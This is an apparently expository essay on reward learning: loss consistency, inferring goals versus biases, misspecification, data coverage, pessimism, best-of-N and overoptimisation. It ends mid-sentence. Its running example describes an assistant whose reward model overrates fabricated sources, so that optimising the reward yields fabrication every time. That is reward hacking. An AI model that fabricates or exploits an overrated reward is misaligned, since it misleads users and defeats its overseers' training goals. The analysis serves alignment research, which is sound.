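A loss is Fisher consistent if minimising it with unlimited data gives the highest score to the action that people choose most often. *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (Shi, Reid and colleagues, 2014) states the test for one context at a time. Whatever the probabilities with which people choose the available actions, every action that scores highest when the expected loss is minimised must also be one of those chosen most often. The test uses the expected loss and allows any scores, so a loss can't fail it because of too little data or too simple a model.

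The margin loss fails this test. Suppose that 40% of drivers between two places take route A, 30% take route B and 30% take route C. The margin is 1 for every alternative, and the model gives the routes the scores (t, 0, 0), with t between 0 and 1. When a driver takes A, the strongest rival scores 0 plus the margin, so the loss is 1 − t. When a driver takes B or C, the strongest rival is A with t plus the margin, so the loss is 1 + t. The expected loss is

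0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t

which is lowest at t = 0. The best fit is therefore a flat reward that ranks no route above another, although A is clearly the most popular. Giving B and C different scores only makes the loss larger.

If 60% of drivers take A and 20% take each of the others, the expected loss becomes

0.6(1 − t) + 0.4(1 + t) = 1 − 0.2t

The best fit is now t = 1, which puts A ahead. Giving A a lead of t lowers the loss by t whenever someone takes A and raises it by t whenever someone doesn't, so the lead improves the fit only if A gets more than half of all choices. With only two routes, the more popular one always does.

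A majority choice becomes rarer as the number of options grows. In the Google Maps comparison, even the best method matched only about half of the drivers' routes, which suggests that many trips had no majority route. This may partly explain why maximum margin planning came last.

Changing the margin helps only in special cases. When the margin varies, it represents the penalty for picking one action when another was right, and a consistent loss should rank the action with the lowest expected penalty first. In *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022) prove that, with more than two actions, this requires the margin to be a distance where, for any three actions, some action (possibly one of the three) lies on a shortest path between each pair. A margin of 1 between every two different actions fails this condition, and so do squared differences. A margin that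 counts the positions where two sequences differ also fails if some position has three or more possible entries, and maximum margin planning often uses a similar margin.

The margin loss does rank the action with the lowest expected margin first when the margin is a distance along a tree, of which a line is the simplest case. Suppose that 40% of drivers take a bend at 30 km/h, 30% at 40 and 30% at 50, and that the margin is the number of 10 km/h steps between two speeds. The expected margin is 0.9 for 30 km/h, 0.7 for 40 and 1.1 for 50, so the loss ranks 40 first. That is the median speed, but the most common is 30, so a developer who wants the most common action would still get the wrong one. For distances in general, Nowak-Vila and colleagues guarantee the lowest expected margin only when one action accounts for at least half of the choices, although they find at least one non-tree distance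 that works without this condition.

Their repair is to change the rival. The restricted max-margin loss compares the observed action with a mixture q of actions:

loss = max over q in Q(a*) of Σₐ q(a) [ R̂(x, a) + m(a*, a) ] − R̂(x, a*)

Here Q(a*) contains only the mixtures for which a* is a best guess. With a margin of 1 everywhere, these are the mixtures in which no action is more probable than a*. In the example with 40% for route A, the expected loss becomes 2/3 − t/15, so A now wins without a majority.

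The restricted loss still fails for some margins, such as squared differences. In *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks*, Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2020) study a loss that allows any mixture but replaces the mixture's average margin with the lowest expected margin that a single guess could achieve against it. They prove that this loss is consistent for every margin that is always larger for a wrong guess than for a right one, and that training with it takes about as much computation as training with the original loss.

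### The softmax model of choice

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, starts from a model of how people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that it has mostly replaced the margin approach. In a single decision, people choose each action with the softmax probability

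P(a | x) = exp(β R(x, a)) / Σ_b exp(β R(x, b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how reliably people pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The learner minimises −log P for the observed actions. In the example with three routes and β = 1, the expected loss is ln(eᵗ + 2) − 0.4t. It is lowest when the model's probability for A, eᵗ / (eᵗ + 2), equals the true 40%, which gives t = ln(4/3), or about 0.29. A therefore gets the highest reward, by a margin that reflects how much more often it is chosen than the other routes. In general, when β = 1, the fitted reward is the logarithm of the choice probability plus a constant. Here the logarithms are about −0.92 for A and −1.20 for each of the others.

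Shi and colleagues propose a weighted blend of this loss and the margin loss. In the example, the blend ranks A first only if the softmax loss has more than 75% of the weight. (Their theorem gives 50%, but its proof doesn't allow for a three-way tie, which is exactly what the flat reward produces.)

In a sequence of decisions, the Boltzmann-rational model replaces R in the formula with Q, the long-run reward from taking an action and then behaving optimally. The maximum causal entropy model instead assumes that people maximise long-run reward plus a bonus for randomness. Cao and colleagues made this assumption when they recovered rewards from how often a demonstrator took each action.

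The softmax model is consistent for any choice probabilities, but reading its scores as rewards requires the strong assumption that the odds between two actions depend only on the gap in their rewards. Mistakes that lose more reward must therefore be rarer than those that lose less. If 30% of drivers take route C because a hedge hides the turning for A, their mistake counts as evidence that C is a good route. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues in which repeated mistakes of this sort led to incorrect inferences.

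The result also depends on what counts as an action. Suppose that B and C are the same road apart from one roundabout. If we treat them as a single route, that route has 60% of the choices and a fitted reward 0.41 above A's, so the ranking reverses even though drivers behave the same way. A wrong value for β doesn't change the ranking, since doubling β only halves the fitted rewards.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from biases

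A driver might never take a toll road, even when it would save half an hour. The driver may hate paying tolls, or may want to get home sooner but never consider the toll road. A navigation system should suggest the toll road only in the second case. Recording more trips would only confirm that the driver avoids toll roads, without showing why.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and p is a planner, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias, and their behaviour is π = p(R). The learner must infer p and R from π. To isolate this problem, they assume that the learner already has an accurate model of the environment and of what the person would do in every state.

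The first step of their argument is that every reward R fits the person's behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores R and produces the person's policy π. Without an assumption about the planner p, the data therefore rule out no reward. Using a result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that for any policy the system might follow, its regret under some candidate reward is at least half the largest possible. Seeing the person in new environments reduces the ambiguity that remains when choices are perfect, but it need not reduce the ambiguity that comes from an unknown planner.

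Learning problems of this type usually become tractable once the learner prefers simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward takes only a few more instructions and yields π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π:

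- a planner that ignores the reward and acts out π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

In the first case, the driver wants nothing. In the second, the driver wants to do exactly what they do. In the third, the driver wants to do the opposite and fails every time. Ranking by simplicity puts all three at or near the top.

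Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than these, because it has to include the person's biases in numerical detail. In experiments on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are rational also vary between cultures, between people in one culture and even with the order of the questions, so behaviour alone doesn't determine them. This conjecture is the least secure part of the argument. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour happens to compute it from their goals and biases, the sensible pair could be nearly as simple as the absurd ones.

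Even then, simplicity would not pick out the right reward. For any pair (p, R), define −p as the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its negative. The pair (−p, −R) then produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R) and takes only a few more symbols to write down. If (p, R) describes a driver who wants to get home and is fairly good at it, (−p, −R) describes a driver who wants to stay away and is correspondingly bad at it. This step doesn't use the conjecture, but it does assume a programming language in which operations such as negation are short. Without that assumption, someone could always design a language in which the right answer has the shortest description.

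People infer one another's goals and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people didn't learn these from observation alone. They argue that a value learner needs some normative assumptions too.

### How accurate the behaviour model has to be

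Any assumption about the planner will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider a learner that assumes one model of behaviour while the data come from another. The learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that explains them under the model it assumes. Skalse and Abate ask whether that reward always has the same best policies as the true reward, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

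For the Boltzmann-rational model, the best policies come out right exactly when the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This is the condition that Fisher consistency relies on, with "best" measured in the long run. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. But the full ranking comes out right only if the learner's sole mistake is the value of β. For the maximum causal entropy model, it comes out right only if the sole mistake is the weight on randomness. Assuming perfect choice is the most fragile option, since no departure from it is safe. (In this version, the learner looks only at which actions the demonstrator takes and ignores how often.)

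None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or transition rule. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats rewards as either equivalent or not, so it doesn't measure how much damage a small error can do. Skalse and Abate (2024) measure this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using the STARC distance, which ranges from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. They show that however small the error in the discount factor or transition rule, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common.

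The bridge conversation shows how this can happen. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.9 preferred hedging first to answering at once, by 0.5 in long-run reward. If the learner uses a factor of 0.89 instead, any reward function with g + 0.89u = 0.5 fits this preference, where g is the immediate advantage of hedging and u is the reward of the later answer. One solution is u = −51 and g = 45.89. With the true factor of 0.9, hedging's long-run advantage is 45.89 − 45.9 = −0.01, so the learned reward favours answering at once.

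This solution needs two huge rewards that almost cancel, and a regulariser would avoid it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class of rewards might rule out such cases, provided that the true reward stays in the class. But limiting the overall size of rewards isn't always enough. They also prove that a tiny change in observed behaviour can lead to a very different inferred reward, even if every candidate has the same size. Two candidates can consist almost entirely of shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour, while their small remainders point in opposite directions. Under the softmax model, both then produce nearly random choices that are very hard to tell apart. The theorems cover what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, not how often a sensible learner would do this badly on human data.

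### Stating how irrational people are

One approach is to make an explicit but weak assumption about rationality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies which rewards a learner can recover from several imperfect demonstrators, given only stated limits on how far each falls short of the best policy. This approach doesn't require a probability model, a ranking of the demonstrations or a perfect expert.

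If both choices were optimal, the driver's two trips in the margin example show that a toll is as bad for the driver as somewhere between 5 and 30 extra minutes. Allowing for a mistake of up to 2 minutes in each choice widens the range to between 3 and 32 minutes. But the 2-minute limit has to be based on information other than the trips, and a limit large enough to cover an ingrained habit could make the range too wide to be useful.

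*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops another common assumption, that the person's policy stays fixed. Someone new to a city may take a bad route this week because they haven't yet found a better one. A value learner that expects the person to improve can avoid concluding from the early trips that they prefer that route.

### Modelling the errors themselves

A more ambitious approach is to learn what mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two ways to do this. One starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a demonstrator's systematic errors. The other trains the planner on tasks where the reward is already known, and assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes on tasks where the reward must be inferred.

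*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a simulated driver with limited attention, who plans using a simplified picture of the road that leaves some objects out. In a grid world, the car earns 100 for reaching its goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, it slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice drives over patches that a fully attentive driver would avoid.

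Standard inverse reinforcement learning attributes this to a preference for ice. The fit was poor even though the researchers supplied the true reward and allowed added bonuses for driving on ice, along with adjustable noise and discounting. The original driver visited two patches between the cones about equally often, while the fitted one mainly visited the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

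With the right model of attention, Banerjee and colleagues could recover the biases. They also tested 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic recordings, and about 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough for reliable estimates. But the learner knew the true reward in every test, and the drivers followed the same attention model that it was fitting. So the experiments show that the wrong model of error can do real damage, but they don't show that a learner can find goals and biases together, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Banerjee and colleagues leave that problem, and tests on human drivers, to later work.

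### Bringing in other evidence

Further evidence can help separate the two, but it also needs interpretation. For example, drivers could be asked whether they mind tolls. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, an answer is another action, and it is informative only if the learner assumes that people usually know and say what they want. That assumption is modest in many cases, and far weaker than assuming that people always choose well.

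*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) combines ordinary demonstrations with a second set, collected after the robot directs the person's attention to features that the first set left unclear. The learner assumes that the same reward underlies both sets but gives each set its own rationality parameters, so it can attribute neglect of a feature in the first set to inattention. The researchers chose those parameters using simulated human feedback.

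Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring in a language model as a judge of bias. For each comparison between two answers, the judge estimates the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that comparison is then

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ sets how much suspected bias is acceptable and k sets how sharply β falls beyond that point. A suspicious choice therefore has little influence on the reward model.

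They tested this on questions designed to provoke 29 biases, with simulated labels that mostly marked the biased answer as better. They then used each reward model to train a language model and counted how often the language model answered correctly. Before this training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | Correct answers with adjusted β |
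|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fisher consistency does not help here, because a consistent loss will rank the most popular choice first, and that choice is wrong. Other fixed values of β did no better because, as the softmax formula implies, they change only the scale of the rewards. With three biased labels for each correct one, the correct answer scores higher only if its label has more than three times the β of each biased label.

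The judge's ability to recognise a bias therefore limits the method. For the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point.

For some biases, the judge's verdicts were also backwards. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out where the verdicts needed reversing, then reversed them. This is a small practical version of the choice between (p, R) and (−p, −R), and they made it using labels from outside the preference data. Those labels were easy to obtain because the test questions had known right answers.

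## How the sampling distribution decides where the model is accurate

Even when every label is correct, a reward model is reliable only where the training data constrain it. Reward regression weights each squared error by the action's probability under the sampling distribution D, so a mistake on an action with probability 0.6 adds 600 times as much to the loss as the same mistake on an action with probability 0.001. If an action has probability zero, the model's score for it comes from the function class, the regulariser and the random starting weights, none of which contains information about what people want.

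### A rare fabrication

Suppose an assistant gives a sourced answer to the bridge question 60% of the time, hedges 39.9% of the time and fabricates 0.1% of the time. Raters label a sample of these answers without error. The fitted model scores sourced and hedged answers correctly but gives a fabrication +2 instead of −1.

| Answer | Share of the data | True reward | Learned reward | Contribution to squared error |
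|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hedged | 0.399 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fabricated | 0.001 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.009 |

The model's mean squared error is 0.009 and its mean absolute error is 0.003. But an assistant that picks the highest-scoring answer fabricates every time and has a regret of 2.0, the largest possible here.

Such an error could easily arise. If one answer in 1,000 is a fabrication, a sample of 1,000 answers contains none with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the data then don't determine the score of a fabrication.

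Testing the model on fresh answers from the same source doesn't help much, because the test weights errors in the same way. Another model might be off by 0.1 on every answer and so have a slightly larger squared error, 0.01. Its regret is zero, because errors of 0.1 can close a gap of at most 0.2 and the smallest gap between two answers is 0.4. A developer who compared the two models by average error would choose the one that always fabricates. Measuring the error for each kind of answer would expose the problem, if the test set contained some fabrications and the developer counted them as a separate kind.

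### From average error to regret

A standard argument connects the error under D to regret. Write π* for the best policy and π̂ for the policy that picks the action with the highest learned reward, and suppose that the contexts in deployment follow the same distribution as those in training. Adding and subtracting the learned reward of both policies splits the regret into three parts:

Regret(π̂) = E[R*(x, π*(x)) − R̂(x, π*(x))] + E[R̂(x, π*(x)) − R̂(x, π̂(x))] + E[R̂(x, π̂(x)) − R*(x, π̂(x))]

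The middle part can't be positive, because π̂ picks the action that R̂ scores highest. Dropping it and taking absolute values in the other two gives

Regret(π̂) ≤ (average absolute error under π*) + (average absolute error under π̂)

The training data measure the error under D, not under either policy. To convert one into the other, define the coverage ratio of a policy as the largest factor by which it takes some action more often than D does:

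C(π) = max π(a | x) / D(a | x), over all contexts and actions

The average error under π weights each action's error by π(a | x), which is at most C(π) · D(a | x). The average under π is therefore at most C(π) times the average under D, and

Regret(π̂) ≤ [ C(π*) + C(π̂) ] · E_D |R̂ − R*|

In the example, the best policy always gives a sourced answer, so its coverage ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The learned policy always fabricates, so its ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000. The bound is (1.7 + 1,000) × 0.003, or about 3.0, while the actual regret is 2.0. Almost all of the gap between them comes from the middle part, which is 1 − 2 = −1.

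The training data also has to cover the contexts the assistant will encounter. If the assistant's search tool was down in 0.1% of the training conversations and is down in 10% of conversations after launch, the ratio for those conversations is 100 times larger, even if the assistant acts as it did before.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures coverage by the average of π(a | x)/D(a | x) over the actions π takes, instead of the maximum. The average works better for regression, which controls squared error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average absolute error under π is at most the square root of the product of this average coverage and the mean squared error under D. For the policy that always fabricates, this bound is √(1,000 × 0.009) = 3, which equals its true average error. For a policy that gives sourced answers 99% of the time and fabricates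 1% of the time, the largest ratio is 10 but the average is 1.7.

No clever use of the same reward model can avoid this dependence altogether. Huang and colleagues prove that for every method there is a problem in which it does worse than some comparison policy by at least

¼ · √(average coverage of the comparison policy × squared error)

whenever that coverage is 16 or more. With a coverage of 1,000 and a squared error of 0.009, the loss is at least 0.75. This is a worst case, and a reward model whose errors happen to fall on harmless actions will do better.

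### What the margin loss covers

The margin loss does not use sampled rewards, but its guarantee similarly depends on which contexts the demonstrator visits and which alternatives the loss compares with the observed action.

Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the best action, the margin is 1 for every alternative, and a wrong choice costs at most L in true reward. Since the loss is at least 1 wherever the model would choose differently from the demonstrator, the regret in each context is at most L times the loss there. If Cₓ is the largest ratio between how often a context occurs in deployment and how often it occurs in the demonstrations, then

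Regret ≤ L · Cₓ · (average margin loss on the demonstrations)

This bound has no ratio for actions, because the loss already takes a maximum over all of them. Suppose that a model scores a sourced answer 1, a hedge 0 and a fabrication 2. If the expert gave a sourced answer, the loss is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, even though the record contains no fabrications. The assumption that the expert chose the best answer replaces the labelled fabrications that regression would need.

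The protection weakens when the learner can't search over all the alternatives, as with a language model, and compares the observed answer with one sampled rival. If the rivals come from the assistant's other answers in the example, 99.75% of them are hedges and 0.25% are fabrications. The loss is 0 against a hedge and 2 against a fabrication, so the average falls from 2 to 0.005. Write q for the smallest probability with which the loss samples an action that the model wrongly prefers. The bound becomes

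Regret ≤ L · Cₓ · (average loss) / q

With L = 2, q = 0.0025 and the same contexts in deployment, this is 2 × 0.005 / 0.0025 = 4, while the actual regret is 2. Sampling the rivals has restored coverage of the actions.

### Why demonstrations rarely show recovery from mistakes

Skilled people avoid the situations that follow from bad mistakes, so their demonstrations don't show how to respond in them. If an expert never invents a source, a user asking to see an invented source has probability zero in the demonstrations. The assistant will face that request if it ever fabricates a source, and the right response is to admit the error.

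Engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, a neural network that learned to steer a van from recordings of a human driver. The driver never strayed far from the middle of the road, so the recordings didn't show how to get back there.

In a sequence of decisions, a low error rate on the demonstrated contexts can therefore be misleading. Suppose a system makes a mistake with probability 1% at each of 100 steps. If it recovers immediately, it gets one step wrong on average. If its first mistake takes it into contexts it can't handle, and it gets every later step wrong too, it gets about 37 steps wrong on average. The error rate on the demonstrated contexts is 1% in both cases.

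A learned reward that captures how a driver weighs time against tolls can help a navigation system plan a new route after a missed turning. This works only if the reward is accurate for the new streets. Weights on time and tolls may carry over, but if each road segment has its own parameter, the training data provide no information about the parameters for segments that nobody drove on.

### Collecting data from the current policy

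One remedy is to let the system act, label what it does, and train again on the old and new data together. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, does this for demonstrations. The learned policy runs, the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached, and the learner adds these answers to its data.

With a reward model, raters label the policy's own answers. In the example, the learned policy fabricates every time, so labelling as many of its answers as there were in the original dataset raises the share of fabrications in the data from 0.1% to about 50%. The old model's squared error rises from 0.009 on the original data to 4.5 on the combined data, and refitting corrects the error.

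Each round reveals only the errors that the current policy runs into. If the model also overrates another rare answer, the assistant may switch to that one, and the raters will need another round. Someone has to keep supplying labels, and the system has to take bad actions to learn that they are bad. In driving, an expert must also judge situations they would never have got into, which may be harder than driving normally.

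Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, analyses what happens when the learner simply trusts its current reward model while collecting data. In each round, the system samples two or more answers, a person picks the best, and the learner refits the reward to all the choices so far. The next answers come from the policy

π(a | x) ∝ π₀(a | x) · exp(η R̂(x, a))

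where π₀ is the original model and η sets how strongly the learned reward shifts it. "Greedy" means that the learner adds no bonus for exploring and no penalty for uncertainty. It still samples answers at random.

This kind of sampling exposes overrated answers much better than underrated ones. In the example with η = 5, the fabrication that the model scores at +2 goes from 0.1% of the answers to 18.5%, so raters soon see it. If the rare answer were instead excellent but the model scored it at −1, the policy would give it only about once in 14 million answers.

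Kang judges each fitted reward only by its top-ranked answer. By this measure, total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds are run. If the learner instead uses a fixed set of n comparisons between answers from π₀, expected regret falls exponentially with n. Wu and colleagues had earlier shown that total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but they measured how well the learner recovered the whole randomised policy. Neither of Kang's regret measures counts the bad answers that people receive while the system collects data.

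The result needs strong assumptions. People's choices must follow the softmax model, the class of candidate rewards must contain the true one and satisfy a compactness condition, and the learner must minimise the training loss exactly. Every candidate in the class must also have a single best answer that leads all the others by at least some fixed amount. These assumptions imply that any candidate with the wrong top answer has an expected loss higher than the true reward's by at least some gap G. The probability that such a candidate fits the data best then falls exponentially with the amount of data, so the total regret over all rounds is finite.

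Coverage enters Kang's formula through G. In the rare-fabrication example, only one random pair of answers in 500 contains a fabrication, so the true reward's expected loss is only 0.0017 lower than the faulty model's. With this gap, Kang's formula for a fixed dataset requires more than a billion comparisons to guarantee regret below 0.1. The formula is very loose, since a few thousand comparisons would usually be enough to rule out this particular model, but the exponential rate still guarantees little when the decisive answers are rare.

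The guarantee for repeated collection is even looser. It multiplies G by exp(−2ηBK), where K is the number of answers in each comparison and B is the largest reward in the class after centring. This factor allows for a policy that drifts away from answers the learner needs to see. The analysis shows that learning can still succeed when the learner trusts the current model, but because the guarantee is looser, it doesn't show that fresh data are better than a fixed dataset.

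In Kang's simulation, regret on the top action fell almost to zero within 100 rounds. There were six possible actions, and the starting policy chose each equally often, so no policy's coverage ratio could exceed 6. Kang also searched for a problem in which the best action's reward always exceeded the next best by at least 0.2. Kang acknowledges that the fitted class broke the assumption of a unique best action, because it included a function that gives every action zero reward. The simulation agrees with the theory in an easy case, but it doesn't test actions that the starting policy rarely chooses.

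### Asking about the cases that matter

A learner that chooses its own questions can have a rater compare a sourced answer with a fabricated one before the policy produces any fabrications.

The usual way to choose a question is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward model's parameters. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, point out that this can waste questions. Many parameter values may produce the same behaviour, and information gain doesn't depend on where people will use the reward. A question about the wording of hedges may be as informative as one about fabrication, even if the assistant will never need to hedge.

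Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and scores each question by how similarly the rewards that remain plausible after the answer would behave. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures the agreement between two rewards with parameters w and w′, such as how similarly they rank a set of outcomes. The learner then asks the question Q that maximises

Σ_q E[ P(q | Q, w) · P(q | Q, w′) · f(w, w′) ] / E[ P(q | Q, w) ]

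where the sum runs over the possible answers q and the expectations are over the current distribution of rewards. Pairs of rewards that both predict an answer get the most weight if the person gives that answer.

Suppose the learner has two equally likely candidates, the true reward and the faulty one that scores a fabrication at +2. Two rewards drawn at random from this distribution have a 50% chance of choosing different answers. Under the softmax model with β = 1, a comparison between a sourced answer and a fabrication reduces this chance of disagreement to about 31% on average. A comparison between a sourced answer and a hedge leaves it at 50%, because both candidates predict the same response.

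The situations used to compute f can come from the deployment environment even if the questions can't. A robot's designers might ask people about simulated movements but measure agreement on a real robot's movements. Ellis and colleagues tested the approach in an artificial environment, on a simulated assistive robot, and on a language task. They report that it improved on information gain by up to 85% at learning rewards that transfer to new domains.

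The method needs a model of how people answer, so it can go wrong by misjudging how rational they are. It also has to sample from the distribution of plausible rewards, and it chooses one question at a time because planning the best series of questions is intractable. More fundamentally, it can ask only about things on which the plausible rewards disagree. If every plausible reward gives the fabrication +2, no question about fabrications will look useful.

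### Pessimism about poorly covered actions

When nobody can collect more data, the system can avoid actions that the existing data cover poorly. This is called pessimism. Lee and colleagues analyse a version that subtracts a penalty from each policy's average learned reward:

penalty = s · √(C̄(π) − 1)

Here C̄(π) is the average, over contexts, of 1 divided by the sampling probability of the action that π takes. The number s is an upper bound on the root-mean-square error after subtracting each context's average error. In the rare-fabrication example, s is about 0.095.

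| Answer | Learned reward | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourced | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Hedged | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fabricated | 2.0 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

The assistant now gives the sourced answer and has no regret, although the reward model is as wrong as before.

The penalty also improves the guarantee. Without it, Lee and colleagues bound regret by 2s · √(C̄ − 1), where C̄ has to allow for the rarest action that any candidate reward might rank first. In the example, this bound is 6.0. With the penalty, the coverage of the best policy alone replaces C̄ in the formula, and the bound falls to 0.15. The data then need to cover good behaviour, but not every action that a faulty model might rank first.

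To apply the penalty, the learner needs the sampling probabilities and a value for s. If a developer guesses 0.03 for s instead of 0.095, the fabrication still scores 1.05, above the sourced answer's 0.98. Lee and colleagues note that choosing a safe s for reward regression requires an upper bound on the misfit ε of the model class. They give a worst-case bound of 2F² + 2R_max², where F is the largest score in the class and R_max is the largest reward. With F = 1 and R_max = 10, this makes s at least 20, and the penalties are far larger than the learned rewards.

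Pessimism also penalizes rare answers whether they are good or overrated. Suppose only 2% of the answers in the data are sourced and 97.9% are hedged, with everything else unchanged. The penalty reduces the sourced answer's score to 0.34 and the hedge's to 0.59, so the assistant always hedges and loses 0.4.

Huang and colleagues apply pessimism when a language model is choosing its answer. Best-of-N has some built-in caution because its coverage ratio can't exceed the number of candidates, N. In the example, best-of-N picks a fabricated answer whenever one is among the candidates, which happens 0.4% of the time with 4 candidates and 63% with 1,000. Increasing N to find better answers therefore also reduces this caution.

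Their alternative separates the two. It aims to give each answer the probability

π(a | x) = D(a | x) · max(0, (R̂(x, a) − λ) / τ)

where D is the language model's own distribution, τ sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The system draws N answers to estimate λ. It then draws fresh answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to the last factor, and returns the first one it accepts. The table shows the resulting policy for the faulty reward model, leaving out the error from having a finite number of draws.

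| Caution (τ) | Sourced | Hedged | Fabricated | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.0% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 89.9% | 0% | 10.1% | 0.20 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 |

For any fixed τ, the guarantee holds however many answers the system draws. With the best τ, the bound matches the unavoidable loss given earlier, up to a constant factor. In theory, τ should be near √(squared error / average coverage of the comparison policy), which is 0.07 in this example and gives a regret of 0.03. However, developers seldom know the squared error or the average coverage. A smaller τ also requires more samples, roughly in proportion to 1/τ.

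### When fixing the reward in advance fails

The remedies so far are meant to improve the reward model or limit how much the system relies on it. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* gives a counterexample to learning first and optimising later, which works because the candidate answers drawn at test time themselves provide information. The paper assumes that every answer is either good or bad, that the class of reward functions contains the true reward, and that the base model gives a good answer with at least some fixed probability in almost every context.

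In its main example, the possible answers have a fixed order, which one could picture as running from cautious to bold. In each context, answers are good up to some unknown threshold and bad after it. The base model gives either the last good answer or the first bad one, with equal probability. The training data shows the threshold only for the contexts it includes, and there are infinitely many others.

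In a new context, a binary reward learned in advance will usually give both candidates the same score or get their order wrong. With 11 possible answers and the threshold equally likely to fall after any of the first ten, such a reward leads to a good choice at most 55% of the time if the system breaks ties at random. (The paper's stated error bound implies 50%, but a reward that guesses one threshold will sometimes guess correctly.) A learner that waits for the candidates can succeed almost every time. It draws enough answers to be nearly certain that at least one is good, then returns the earliest in the order, which must be good if any of them is.

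This strategy is a form of pessimism, since it accepts only an answer that is good under every remaining candidate reward. The paper gives another example, with two possible answers, A and B, in which neither meets that standard. A is good in every context except possibly one, which the learner can't identify, and B is certain to be good only in that one. In a context that didn't appear in training, A is bad under some rewards that fit the data and B is bad under others, so the pessimistic learner accepts neither. Yet always choosing A would be wrong in at most one context.

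The paper's general method learns to compare answers instead of scoring them. It trains on pairs with one good and one bad answer, compares every pair of candidates at test time, and returns the answer with the most wins. If every comparison between a good and a bad answer is correct, the method always returns a good answer, because each good candidate beats all b bad ones, while a bad candidate can beat at most the other b − 1.

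The method has a guarantee exactly when the alignment dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of answer pairs such that, for every way of labeling one answer in each pair good and the other bad, some reward in the class matches the labels. In the threshold example it is zero, because no reward in the class makes a later answer good and an earlier one bad.

Coverage is still essential, because the theorem requires more candidates when the base model rarely gives a good answer. If the base model gives a good answer at least 20% of the time, keeping the failure rate below 1% requires 27 candidates, which means 351 comparisons. If it gives a good answer only 0.1% of the time, it requires about 5,300 candidates. Training also requires a good-or-bad label for every answer in each set of candidates, far more labeling than the usual single comparison.

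The paper's open question about real-valued rewards is easy to answer in the threshold example. A score that falls from each answer to the next would always rank the earliest candidate highest, but the system couldn't use it to determine which answers are good.

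## What strong optimisation does to a small error

Even if a reward model's errors average zero over all possible answers, its error on the answer an optimiser picks can be large and positive. An answer can score highest because it is good or because the model overrates it, so searching for high scores also tends to select overrated answers.

Best-of-N selection shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the true rewards of a language model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model adds an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true reward of an answer with learned reward r. When both means are zero, it is

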